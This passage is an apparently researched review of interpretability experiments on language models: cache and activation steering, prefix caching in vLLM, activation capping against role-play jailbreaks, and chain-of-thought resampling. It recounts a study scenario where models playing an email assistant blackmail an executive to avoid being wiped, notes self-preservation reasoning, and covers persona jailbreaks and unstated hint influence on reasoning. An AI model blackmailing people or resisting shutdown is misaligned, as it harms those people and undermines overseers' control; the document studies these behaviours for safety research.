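The cache steering of Belitsky and colleagues makes practical use of this persistence. At each layer $l$, the edit to one token at the end of the prompt is

$$K_l^* = K_l + c^k S_l^k, \qquad V_l^* = V_l + c^v S_l^v$$

Belitsky and colleagues aim to make small models reason step by step. To get the vectors $S_l^k$ and $S_l^v$, they write pairs of prompts with worked examples. One prompt in each pair includes reasoning written by GPT-4o, and the other gives only the answers. They subtract the keys and values at the last token of the second prompt from those of the first, then average over the pairs. They also add a neutral token, such as a newline, to the prompt so that the edited entry is already in the cache when the model generates its first word.

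On Llama-3.2-1B, the method worked best with strengths of about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values. Changing the key strength between 0 and 0.4 made little difference, so the method works on this model even with the keys unedited. Its effect seems to depend mostly on the values that later tokens read from the edited position, and less on how much they attend to it.

The edit made answers much longer. With it, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 297 tokens on average, compared with 156 without steering and 175 when prompted to think step by step. In 19 of 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks, cache steering gave higher accuracy than ordinary steering, often by only a point or two. The exceptions were mostly in school maths, where each method did better on three of the six models. Qwen2-0.5B, for example, solved 18.0% of those problems with cache steering, 23.8% with ordinary steering and 17.4% with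 neither. Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as the unedited model, while ordinary steering took about 15.

Llama-3.1-70B improved from 66.2% to 73.6% on a set of harder maths problems. On difficult science questions, it improved from 40.4% to 45.0%, the same gain as when it was prompted to think step by step. The tests on this model did not include the comparison to ordinary steering.

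Once an answer has begun with "Step 1", that text itself leads the model to continue in steps, so the edit to one token's cache entry may not directly control the hundreds of tokens that follow. Belitsky and colleagues' tests of reasoning styles suggest that the first words matter a lot. On a model with 360 million parameters, the vector for reasoning by analogy produced that style in 90% of answers, which began with "Just like". A rarer style, with each premise in square brackets, appeared in only 15%. To find out how long the cache edit matters, one could restore the original entry after the first sentence and see whether the style continues.

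The method also changes how a model answers rather than changing a specific plan. If the model had already stored a decision in the cache entries of earlier prompt tokens, as Li found, an edit to the last token would leave those entries in place and have to outweigh them.

Steering can also act on the residual stream during prefill only. *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* trains vectors for a few tokens at the start or end of the prompt, such as the first four and last two. It reports that this steers a model towards a concept without reducing its general ability, whereas steering the full sequence can reduce it. After prefill, the effect depends on the cache and on the words the model has written since.

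### What happens to an edit in a serving system

In a deployed system, the serving software decides how long cached entries last. According to the survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), standard methods such as H2O save memory by permanently discarding the entries of selected tokens, which works poorly for long conversations. If the edited token's entries are discarded, the model can no longer use them when it processes later tokens, but other entries that it computed from them remain. RocketKV-MT instead keeps all entries and restricts which ones the model can use in the current turn. An edit could then have no direct effect in one turn but affect the model directly again in the next.

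A system may also discard a conversation's whole cache and recompute it later. *FastSwitch* (2024) describes how a busy server can take memory from less urgent requests to serve an urgent one, which invalidates their stored caches. In a dataset of 100,000 chats, 78% had more than one turn, with an average of 5.5 turns, so this can happen several times in one conversation. Recomputation erases an edit unless the software applies it again, so whether the edit lasts could depend on how busy the server is.

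Many systems also share cache entries between requests. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, stores the cache in blocks and reuses them for any request that starts with the same tokens, such as a shared system prompt. An activation edit doesn't change the tokens, so an engine that compares only tokens can't distinguish an edited prefix from an unedited one.

Suppose an unsteered request has already filled the cache for a 1,000-token system prompt, and a researcher then sends the same prompt with steering on every token. If the engine reuses the stored blocks, it skips prefill for those tokens, and the steering never acts on them. The researcher may wrongly conclude that steering the prompt doesn't work. If the steered request comes first and the engine stores its blocks, other users who later send the same prompt would get the edited blocks without asking for them.

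A report on vLLM's forum, *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, shows what the second error might look like. A user found that after one request fell into endless repetition, other requests with the same prefix did too. Slightly changing the system prompt stopped the repetition. The user suspected the cached prefix but hadn't confirmed this, and the report doesn't involve steering.

There is little public documentation of how steering and prefix caching interact. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) presents a plug-in for steering models inside vLLM. Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, lets a user steer chosen layers and positions for one request while the engine processes others in the same batch. Its project page explains how it keeps those requests apart but doesn't mention prefix caching. *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O*, a February 2026 feature request for the related project vLLM-Omni, describes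 prefix caching as "effectively unavailable" in workflows that take hidden states as input or return them. Not reusing cached prefixes avoids both errors, but the model then has to process the shared prompt again for every request.

Belitsky and colleagues present cache steering as easy to combine with existing inference software, but according to a reply in another forum thread, *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?*, vLLM has no public interface for reading or changing cached blocks. Using the method there would mean modifying the engine. It would also need to copy a shared block before editing it, or include the edit in the key it uses to look up blocks. Researchers who steer through an unmodified engine can at least test for reused entries by clearing the cache, repeating the steered request and comparing the outputs.

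## Experiments that steer every generated token

After an edit at one position, the model can still recover the old plan from other positions. If an edit stops early, its effect on later tokens depends on what it leaves in the cache. Steering every generated token avoids both problems, but the prompt still states the task, and if steering starts only when the answer begins, the prompt's cached entries stay unedited.

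McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied whether a model returns to its task under these conditions. They asked five models from the Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability or organise a closet. They added the direction of a feature unrelated to the question at one layer, on every generated token. The features came from auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 and counted a new attempt only where the steered model explicitly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right".

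In one run, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while the steering pushed it towards a feature for body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering was on throughout and still affected the second attempt, which mentioned Snell's law, a formula from optics.

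McKenzie and colleagues call this kind of recovery endogenous steering resistance, and they found that it was rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models did so in less than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering provokes them.

How often steering overrides the question depends on its strength, which the researchers set separately for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 on average, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers. They note that most steered answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed, so an average of 30 could include a sizeable minority that never left the topic. Neither those answers nor ones that drift back to the question without announcing it count as recoveries. A second judge that looked for silent recoveries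 was unreliable, because a human gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers it had rated 8 or more. The 3.8% is therefore the rate of successful explicit restarts, and the task may have survived the steering more often.

The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80 because recovery was easier to see there, although the features came from layer 50. They suspect that an earlier edit leaves the model more layers in which to correct it. The choice of features seems to matter less. When they steered with directions computed from random Wikipedia articles instead, the rate was 3.6%, though from only 278 answers.

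### How much the text explains

A model may start again only because it has processed a question followed by several sentences that don't answer it, without detecting the steering. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings of 500 to 2,000 characters from steered answers by Llama-3.3-70B and had the same model continue them without steering.

The unsteered model started again in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model started again in only 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts helped. So the text is enough to cause a restart, and steering makes restarts both rarer and less successful. (The 2% to 3% is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because this test needed long off-topic openings, which excludes answers that recovered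 early.)

Even without steering, roughly nine in ten continuations contained no explicit restart. The model may have returned to the question without marking the change in the text, or it may have continued with the wrong topic because the opening had established it. In the second case, steering would have had a lasting effect through the text alone.

The harder thing to explain is how an answer stays on topic after the restart, when the steering is still pushing every new token away. Recent on-topic text could be responsible, since each sentence about probability makes another one more likely. McKenzie and colleagues compared three conditions for 447 recoveries, with a simpler relevance score than in the main experiment:

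| Condition, with steering on | Average score |
|---|---|
| No opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation of a clean on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The clean passage came from an unsteered run and was as long as the text that followed the restart. It raised the score by 21.8 points over the baseline, while the model's own text raised it by 45.8 points, 2.1 times as much. On-topic text in general therefore explains roughly half of the effect.

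For the other half, the researchers suggest several explanations. The model's own correction may be better context than a generic passage on the same subject because it marks the earlier text as a mistake. The restart may also trigger other internal computations, or the model may use the steering as information about what to suppress.

Selection may also account for some of the difference. The paper defines a recovery as an answer that improved after the restart. If all 447 cases met that definition, the third condition contains only successes, while the second includes continuations that failed. A fairer test would start from the words of the restart, let the steered model continue several times, and score all the results.

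A model that has gone off course in these experiments can recover without a stored plan, because the prompt contains the whole task and the model can derive the answer again from the question. If the model had formed a plan internally and never written it down, it would have no such text to recover the plan from, and steering every token might remove the plan more easily.

### Features and instructions that change the rate

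McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the restarts. They compared activations on questions paired with their own answers and on questions paired with shuffled ones, and found 26 features that differed. They then set these to zero while steering. In a separate experiment, they left the features alone and added a sentence to the prompt that told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

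| Condition, with steering on | Answers with a restart | Answers that improved |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Instruction to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the 26 selected features cut restarts by 25%, while removing random features with similar activity did not, so the selected features contribute to restarts. But about half of them were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, and several seem to respond to formatting or document structure. As a group, they don't look like a dedicated mechanism for monitoring the topic.

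The evidence from new questions is also limited. On 20 questions not used to find the features, the ablation reduced improved answers from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from roughly 12 to 9 of the about 240 answers per condition. Restarts fell more clearly, from 9.6% to 5.9%.

The instruction had a much larger effect than the ablation. It more than quadrupled the restarts, but still only about half of them improved the answer. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without raising the success rate. A model can apparently learn to restart more often without getting better at resisting the steering.

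If steering is used as a safeguard, whoever writes the prompt can include the instruction and make the model more likely to undo the edit, because steering doesn't change the prompt. However, McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering meant to make a model safer, and a model may respond differently to steering towards honesty than to steering towards body positions.

### Weighing steering against examples

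The restart experiments show that text can work against steering, but not how much text it takes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an equation for a simple case. They asked models whether they would make certain statements, such as one that a psychopath might agree with. Before each question, the prompt contained up to 128 examples of similar questions with the answers that fit this persona. With enough examples, a model starts to answer in the same way. The researchers also steered the model towards or away from the persona and measured how the two influences combined:

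$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives the persona's answer, so the left side is the log odds of that answer. $N$ is the number of examples, and $m$ is the steering strength, which is negative when steering pushes away from the persona. The constant $a$ is the change in log odds per unit of steering, and $b$ is the log odds with no steering and no examples. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the examples, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, makes each additional example count less than the one before.

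The equation comes from Bayes' rule, by which the log odds of a hypothesis are its prior log odds plus a term for the evidence, which here is the examples. This term would grow in proportion to $N$ if each example counted equally, but earlier work had found that models learn from examples at a diminishing rate, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the term by $N^{-\alpha}$.

Steering changes the prior. Suppose the network measures a concept by taking the dot product of the residual vector $v$ with some direction $w$. Adding $m$ times a steering vector $d$ gives

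$$w \cdot (v + m\,d) = w \cdot v + m\,(w \cdot d)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $v$, so steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

The examples outweigh everything else once the log odds exceed zero, where $p$ is one half. Setting the left side to zero gives $\gamma N^{1-\alpha} = -(a\,m + b)$, and therefore

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

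This applies when $a\,m + b$ is negative. Otherwise the model gives the persona's answer at least half the time without any examples.

In an invented example with $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the crossover without steering is at $N^* = 4^2 = 16$ examples. Steering against the persona with $a\,m = -2$ means the examples have to overcome 6 instead of 4, which moves the crossover to $6^2 = 36$. At 16 examples, the steered model has log odds of $-2$ and gives the persona's answer only about 12% of the time, so the steering works well there, but by 36 examples the model is evenly split. Doubling the steering to $a\,m = -4$ moves the crossover to 64.

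In this equation, steering at a fixed strength can delay the change but never prevent it, because $a\,m$ stays constant while the last term keeps growing. An edit that looks reliable with short prompts could therefore fail with long ones.

The equation fits very well within the range Bigelow and colleagues tested. For five personas on Llama-3.1-8B, its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on average, and the predicted crossovers correlated with the actual ones at 0.97. The equation also worked on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, and on a task where the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

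But the range was limited to 0 to 128 examples and, for Llama-3.1-8B, to values of $m$ between $-3$ and 3 for three personas and between $-1.5$ and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no, however many examples the prompt contained. A researcher therefore can't keep offsetting additional examples just by steering harder. The equation also describes averages over 100 sets of examples, not individual prompts.

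The equation applies to free text only by analogy, because Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of a single short answer and don't specify which token positions they steered. Their experiments don't show what happens when a model writes a long text under steering and that text becomes part of the evidence. By analogy, in the probability example, each sentence about body positions would count as evidence for the steered topic, and each sentence about probability after the restart would count as evidence against it. That would fit the benefit of a clean on-topic passage.

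### Editing concepts that the model could put into words

The strongest evidence that a broad edit can change a plan comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They edited Claude models at every token position across a range of layers, instead of pushing towards one concept at one layer. They chose the directions to edit with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary that tends to make the model write that token now or later.

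The lens starts from the effect of a small change in the residual vector at position $p$ and layer $l$ on the vector that leaves the last layer $L$ at the same or a later position $p'$. Averaging over positions and 1,000 texts gives a matrix for each layer:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{p'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_p^{(l)}}\right], \qquad p' \ge p$$

Multiplying this average by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction per token. Averaging isolates what a direction does across many contexts. Later positions matter because a plan concerns words the model has not yet written.

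In one experiment, the model's couplet began "The soldier marched into the night," and continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight". Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the components along the directions for "fight" and "light" at every position and left the rest of each vector unchanged. The line now ended in "morning light".

The edit changed both the rhyme and the word before it, so this plan meets both the forward and the backward condition. The edit also succeeded, whereas Maar and colleagues could only partly steer Gemma models from one word to another within a rhyme family. But this is only one example, and the new plan agreed with the text because "light" rhymes with "night" just as "fight" does. A replacement such as "fear", which doesn't rhyme with "night", would be a harder test.

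Gurnee and colleagues tested the method more widely on questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must identify a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

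These experiments also show how a concept can come back within a single pass through the layers. Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each unstated concept by another method and split it into the part that the lens directions capture and the remainder. Swapping only the remainder changed the answer in 28% of 90 prompts. This fell to 6% when they also held the lens components at their normal values. Most of the effect had therefore come from later layers, which computed the new concept's lens components from the swapped remainder.

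The same route could undo an ablation. If a researcher removes the lens direction for "fight" at one layer, later layers might recompute it from whatever else in the vector encodes the planned word. Holding the component along that direction fixed at every later layer would prevent this, which is a good reason to edit a range of layers as well as every position.

### What survives when the edit covers every position

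Gurnee and colleagues also removed verbalizable concepts in bulk. At each token position, in a band of layers, they found the ten most active lens directions and removed the activation vector's component along each. They spared any direction whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens in an unedited run, so that the model could still write its upcoming words. They ran light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers.

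Even the heavy ablation hardly affected Sonnet 4.5's performance at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging the sentiment of a text or finding an answer in a given passage. But it reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero on questions with an unstated middle step. Summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of the unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The text stayed fluent but often lost details that depended on the wider context, such as the historical setting of a speech.

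The ablation did much less harm on school maths problems when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations. The ablation spares the most likely next tokens, which probably helps because the model can still write down an intermediate number once it has reached it.

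Some behaviour survives because it uses information in directions the edit doesn't change. Gurnee and colleagues had the model continue passages whose lines were all about the same length, which requires it to keep track of how many characters it has written. At every position, they changed the lens components for all numbers in the forties to those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties. This changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when they asked for the line length in one passage, but it didn't change where the model broke the line when continuing that passage.

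The model must therefore have had the length in some form that the edit didn't change. Similarly, the model was asked to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" while it processed the question changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could also have taken the language from the passage itself.

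The line-break result is the more worrying one for anyone who wants to remove a plan. The edit covered every position and clearly changed the model's reports but not its behavior. The lens directions account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer, and each stands for a single token, so a plan that has no one-word name could easily lie outside them. A researcher who checked the edit by asking the model about its plan could conclude that the edit had worked while the model was still using the plan.

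### Capping activations at every token

Adding the same vector to every token disturbs the tokens that need no correction as much as those that do. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead use a conditional edit to keep models from drifting out of their usual helpful persona during long conversations. To find a direction for this persona, they averaged a model's activations while it answered as itself, then subtracted its average activations while it fully played other roles, such as a ghost or a bard. They started with 275 roles.

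At each chosen layer, they then apply the rule

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\left(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0\right)$$

where $h$ is the residual vector, $v$ the persona direction with unit length and $\tau$ the lowest value allowed along it. If $h \cdot v$ is at least $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If $\tau$ is 5 and $h \cdot v$ is 3, the minimum is $-2$, so the rule adds $2v$ and brings the value up to 5. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping, although here it sets a floor.

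In the equation of Bigelow and colleagues, ordinary steering contributes a fixed amount, which the text can eventually outweigh in a long context. With a floor, the edit grows as the text pushes the activation's component along $v$ lower, so that component never falls below $\tau$ at the layers where the rule applies. The text can still influence the answer through other directions and other layers.

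Lu and colleagues found that capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful. The best settings capped activations at every token in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested these settings on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with an instruction to play a character likely to comply. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence.

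This is a large effect for an edit to one direction, but many harmful answers remain. Without capping, prompts of this kind succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the three models Lu and colleagues studied. A 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of 26% to 35%.

In one conversation, the first message was an instruction for Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading. The capped model still took on the role, but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. The instruction was still in the prompt, and the model still followed the part that didn't conflict with the edit. In another conversation, a simulated user became convinced that they had discovered a new kind of mind in the model. The uncapped model encouraged this belief, while the capped one answered more cautiously and guided the user towards healthier behaviour.

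For these comparisons, Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping on from the start, so the capped model also had different earlier replies in its context. Some of the improvement late in a conversation may come from those calmer replies rather than directly from the cap. Switching the cap off halfway through would show how much effect the earlier replies have on their own.

Another of their results suggests that the benefit might not last. Lu and colleagues tried to predict a model's position along the persona direction from the latest user message. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on the model's previous position. If so, the model largely derives its persona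 again at each turn, and one more message of the same kind could make it drift once the cap is off. But the messages themselves depend on the earlier conversation, so the analysis can't fully separate the two influences.

A persona is also much broader than a plan for a particular word or action. Lu and colleagues could measure a persona from thousands of answers and set a normal range for it. To cap a specific plan, a researcher would first have to find a direction that represents it in the contexts where the model might form it. The tests also didn't cover models that reason in writing before they answer, because Lu and colleagues switched that mode off in Qwen.

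## Experiments that change the written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, each sentence it writes becomes input for the next. A researcher can change this input directly by cutting off a chain of thought after some sentence, deleting or replacing that sentence, and letting the model continue. The model then processes the altered text from the beginning, so the cache holds no entries from the old version. If the deleted idea comes back, the model must have either read it elsewhere in the remaining text or derived it again from that text.

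Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a reasoning model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word before each reset. Anything the person needs later has to be on the board, but the board needn't show all the work, because the person could do several calculations and write down only the result. Levy and colleagues argue that tokens are the only thing that persists between a model's steps. That holds for an ordinary run, but after an activation edit the key-value cache can also carry effects from one step to the next.

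### Why one chain of thought can mislead

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested how models continue when a sentence is missing. In their main scenario, the model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. Models sometimes decide to blackmail Kyle. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

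A single chain of thought is weak evidence of why a model made its decision, because the model samples its tokens and could have written many other chains from the same prompt. Readers can also mistake a sentence that reports a decision for one that causes it. In a separate experiment on job applications, a rejection followed the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect of its own because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

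Macar and colleagues therefore keep the text before a sentence $S_i$, let the model write the rest again 100 times, and compare the outcomes with those that follow when the sentence is present. They sort outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and measure the sentence's importance as

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

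Here $A$ is the outcome with the original sentence $S_i$ present, $A'$ is the outcome after resampling, and $T_i$ is the new sentence that replaces $S_i$. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only the reruns in which the two sentences differ in meaning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two distributions are the same and increases as they become more different.

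By this measure, all types of sentences in the blackmail chains looked about equally important. But a model can write the same idea again a few sentences later, which leaves the outcome unchanged and can make a very important idea look unimportant.

### Counting how often an idea returns

The resilience score counts how many times an idea comes back after removal. In an invented example, the chain contains a plan to email Kyle and threaten to reveal the affair. The researchers cut the chain just before that sentence and let the model continue. It starts drafting a reply to a worried colleague, but four sentences later it considers telling Kyle what it knows about the affair. This is close enough in meaning to the removed sentence to count as a return, so the score rises to one, and the researchers cut again just before the new sentence. This time the model writes to the board about the risks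 of the wipe and doesn't mention the affair again, so the procedure stops with a score of one.

Macar and colleagues check whether an idea has returned by representing each sentence as a vector and finding the new sentence most similar to the original. They count it as a match if the similarity is above the median. This test is fairly loose, and an idea removed early is followed by more text that could contain a match than one removed near the end.

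They then recalculate importance using only the reruns in which the idea never returned. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category in all four models. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a decision between two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 53%. Sentences that formulate a plan were harder to remove and had higher importance.

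The result for plans follows partly from how the effect is measured. If the model never again mentions anything like threatening Kyle during a rerun, the rerun is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever the original sentence contributed. The result for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, since a model could easily blackmail Kyle without mentioning its survival. But that result covers only the sentences the model writes. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, and a model could draw a motive from them at every step without writing it down. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such internal representations.

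A high score also doesn't show how the plan came back. An earlier sentence may already point out that the affair gives Alex leverage, so most of the plan is still in the text. If the researchers deleted that sentence too, the model could still find the affair in the emails and work out the threat again. They would have to remove every earlier trace of the plan from the reasoning, while keeping the emails, to tell whether the model recovered the plan from its earlier reasoning or worked it out again from the emails.

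### Sentences the model wouldn't have written

Researchers often test a chain of thought by inserting a sentence of their own. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from a different chain by the same model. These insertions had little effect on the final rate of blackmail. The researchers also let the model generate many possible next sentences and chose ones with the intended meaning. The chosen sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

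This difference was barely visible in the text right after the insertion. The model changed its approach within the next 128 characters in 65% of cases after a handwritten sentence and in 67% after a resampled one. Some of those changes may have led back to the original plan, and others never moved away from it. In one example, the model was thinking about Kyle's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" It then considered using Kyle's affair to get him removed.

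Macar and colleagues think foreign sentences have weak effects because they are out of place, so the model ignores or corrects them. Another possible reason is that the resampled sentences were more specific. For example, "However, that's speculative" objects directly to the idea before it, while "But I'm not sure" could follow almost anything. The pattern was less clear in maths problems, where resampled sentences had no immediate effect more often than handwritten ones (32% against 9%).

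A failed text edit is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as a failed activation edit. If a model keeps planning blackmail after an objection is inserted into its reasoning, the plan may be robust, or the objection may have been easy to dismiss.

### A hint that survives its own deletion

Text can carry an influence that none of its sentences mention. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

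They then deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first $i$ sentences of the chain, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Because the model processed the new prompt from scratch, nothing in its cache came directly from the hint, so the hint must have influenced the answer through the sentences themselves.

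Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning." The hint makes the model slightly more likely to recall one fact than another, or to accept a step it would otherwise have questioned. The word "Wait," which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

However, they chose only chains that had ended in the hinted answer, and some of those might have ended there without a hint. Any chain that reaches a wrong answer probably makes that answer more likely when a model continues from part of it. Comparing these chains with unhinted ones that made the same mistake would show how much of the effect is specific to the hint. Either way, half-finished reasoning can make a model more likely to reach an answer that the reasoning hasn't yet stated.

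### How models recover from an altered step

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a much larger test of recovery in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, using nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose 1,157 problems in maths, science and logic that all the models had solved. They cut each model's correct chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, changed it in one of seven ways, and let the same model continue eight times.

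Two of the changes were meant to be harmless: a correct step written by another model, and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far. Another two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were misleading: a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic.

One problem is to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is written in front of it. The researchers replaced a step 30% of the way through the reasoning with a passage about the abolition of slavery in the United States. The model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, wrote that the passage was about slavery and the Civil War while the problem was about a two-digit number, and added "Let me refocus." When they instead inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, it wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back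 to the conditions in the problem. Those conditions are enough to recover the lost step, since writing a 5 in front of $N$ gives $500 + N$, so $500 + N = 9N - 12$ and $N = 64$.

Most models recovered from most changes. When the reasoning was cut at the 30% point, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got at least five of the eight continuations right on 65.3% of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model on 94.0%, and QwQ-32B on 99.3%. The lowest figure may exaggerate the damage, because a small model can also fail when it solves a problem a second time with no change to its reasoning. The two strongest models kept their accuracy above 99% through five wrong steps in a row, with time to reason after each.

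The researchers also had one model continue another's altered chain. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the smallest model, while the smallest model recovered on only 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B. The stronger model's earlier steps helped the smallest model very little. When the chain is altered this early, models seem to recover mainly by working the problem out again, although the steps before the cut are still available.

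Recovery usually made the reasoning longer. The table gives the average change in length for three of the models, not counting the inserted text:

| Model | Wikipedia text | Wrong step | False fact | Unrelated reasoning | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +665% | +32% | +66% | +146% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +54% | +10% | +15% | +22% | −62% |
| QwQ-32B | +167% | +16% | +18% | +35% | −44% |

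Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than the misleading changes did. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a loss of doubt. Normally about 15% of sentences in a chain express doubt, and the share rises briefly after most changes. After a paraphrase, which tends to remove hedges, the share was about 8%, and most models stopped reasoning sooner. But for two models, paraphrasing more than tripled the length of the reasoning, so this explanation doesn't fit all of them.

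Adding "Wait" after the change tests more directly whether doubt helps. On logic problems, it raised recovery by 20.5 points when the change inserted unrelated reasoning 10% of the way through, but by about three points or less for the other changes made at the same position. Doubt seems to help most when the inserted text looks like a normal start to some other task.

Some models reason from an inserted error without returning to the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an example in which Gemma-2-9B, an older model, had to put three objects in order. The researchers inserted a step that correctly placed A to the left of B and B to the left of C, but then wrongly placed A to the right of C. The model used this last claim and answered C, A, B.

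### What a model can't recompute in a single pass

In all of these tests, the model could go on reasoning after the change. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the model's accuracy when the whole chain of reasoning is removed and it has to answer at once. The limit holds for any transformer, regardless of its training.

The number of layers limits how many operations a model can perform in succession during one pass. A longer text lets the model do more operations in parallel, but not more in succession. Each token that the model writes and then processes adds another pass, so a model writing a chain of thought can carry out many steps that each depend on the last.

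He and colleagues treat a pass as a circuit of logic gates whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose size grows at most polynomially. Some gates take a majority vote, which allows the circuit to count. They call such circuits shallow, and the best accuracy that any of them reaches is the ceiling of the task. Suppose someone replaces a finished chain with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots, random tokens or the question repeated. The theorem is that

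$$\text{accuracy after replacement} \;\le\; \mathrm{shallow}_n(d, s)$$

where $n$ is the length of the input and the right side is the best accuracy of shallow circuits with depth up to $d$ and size up to $n^s$. The constants $d$ and $s$ depend only on the model and the method of replacement.

Replacing the chain discards the results of all the passes the model used to write it, even if there were thousands. The answer then depends only on the question, the replacement and the final pass. One shallow circuit can produce the replacement and another can carry out the final pass, and the two in succession still form a shallow circuit. This proves that the model can't do better than the best shallow circuit.

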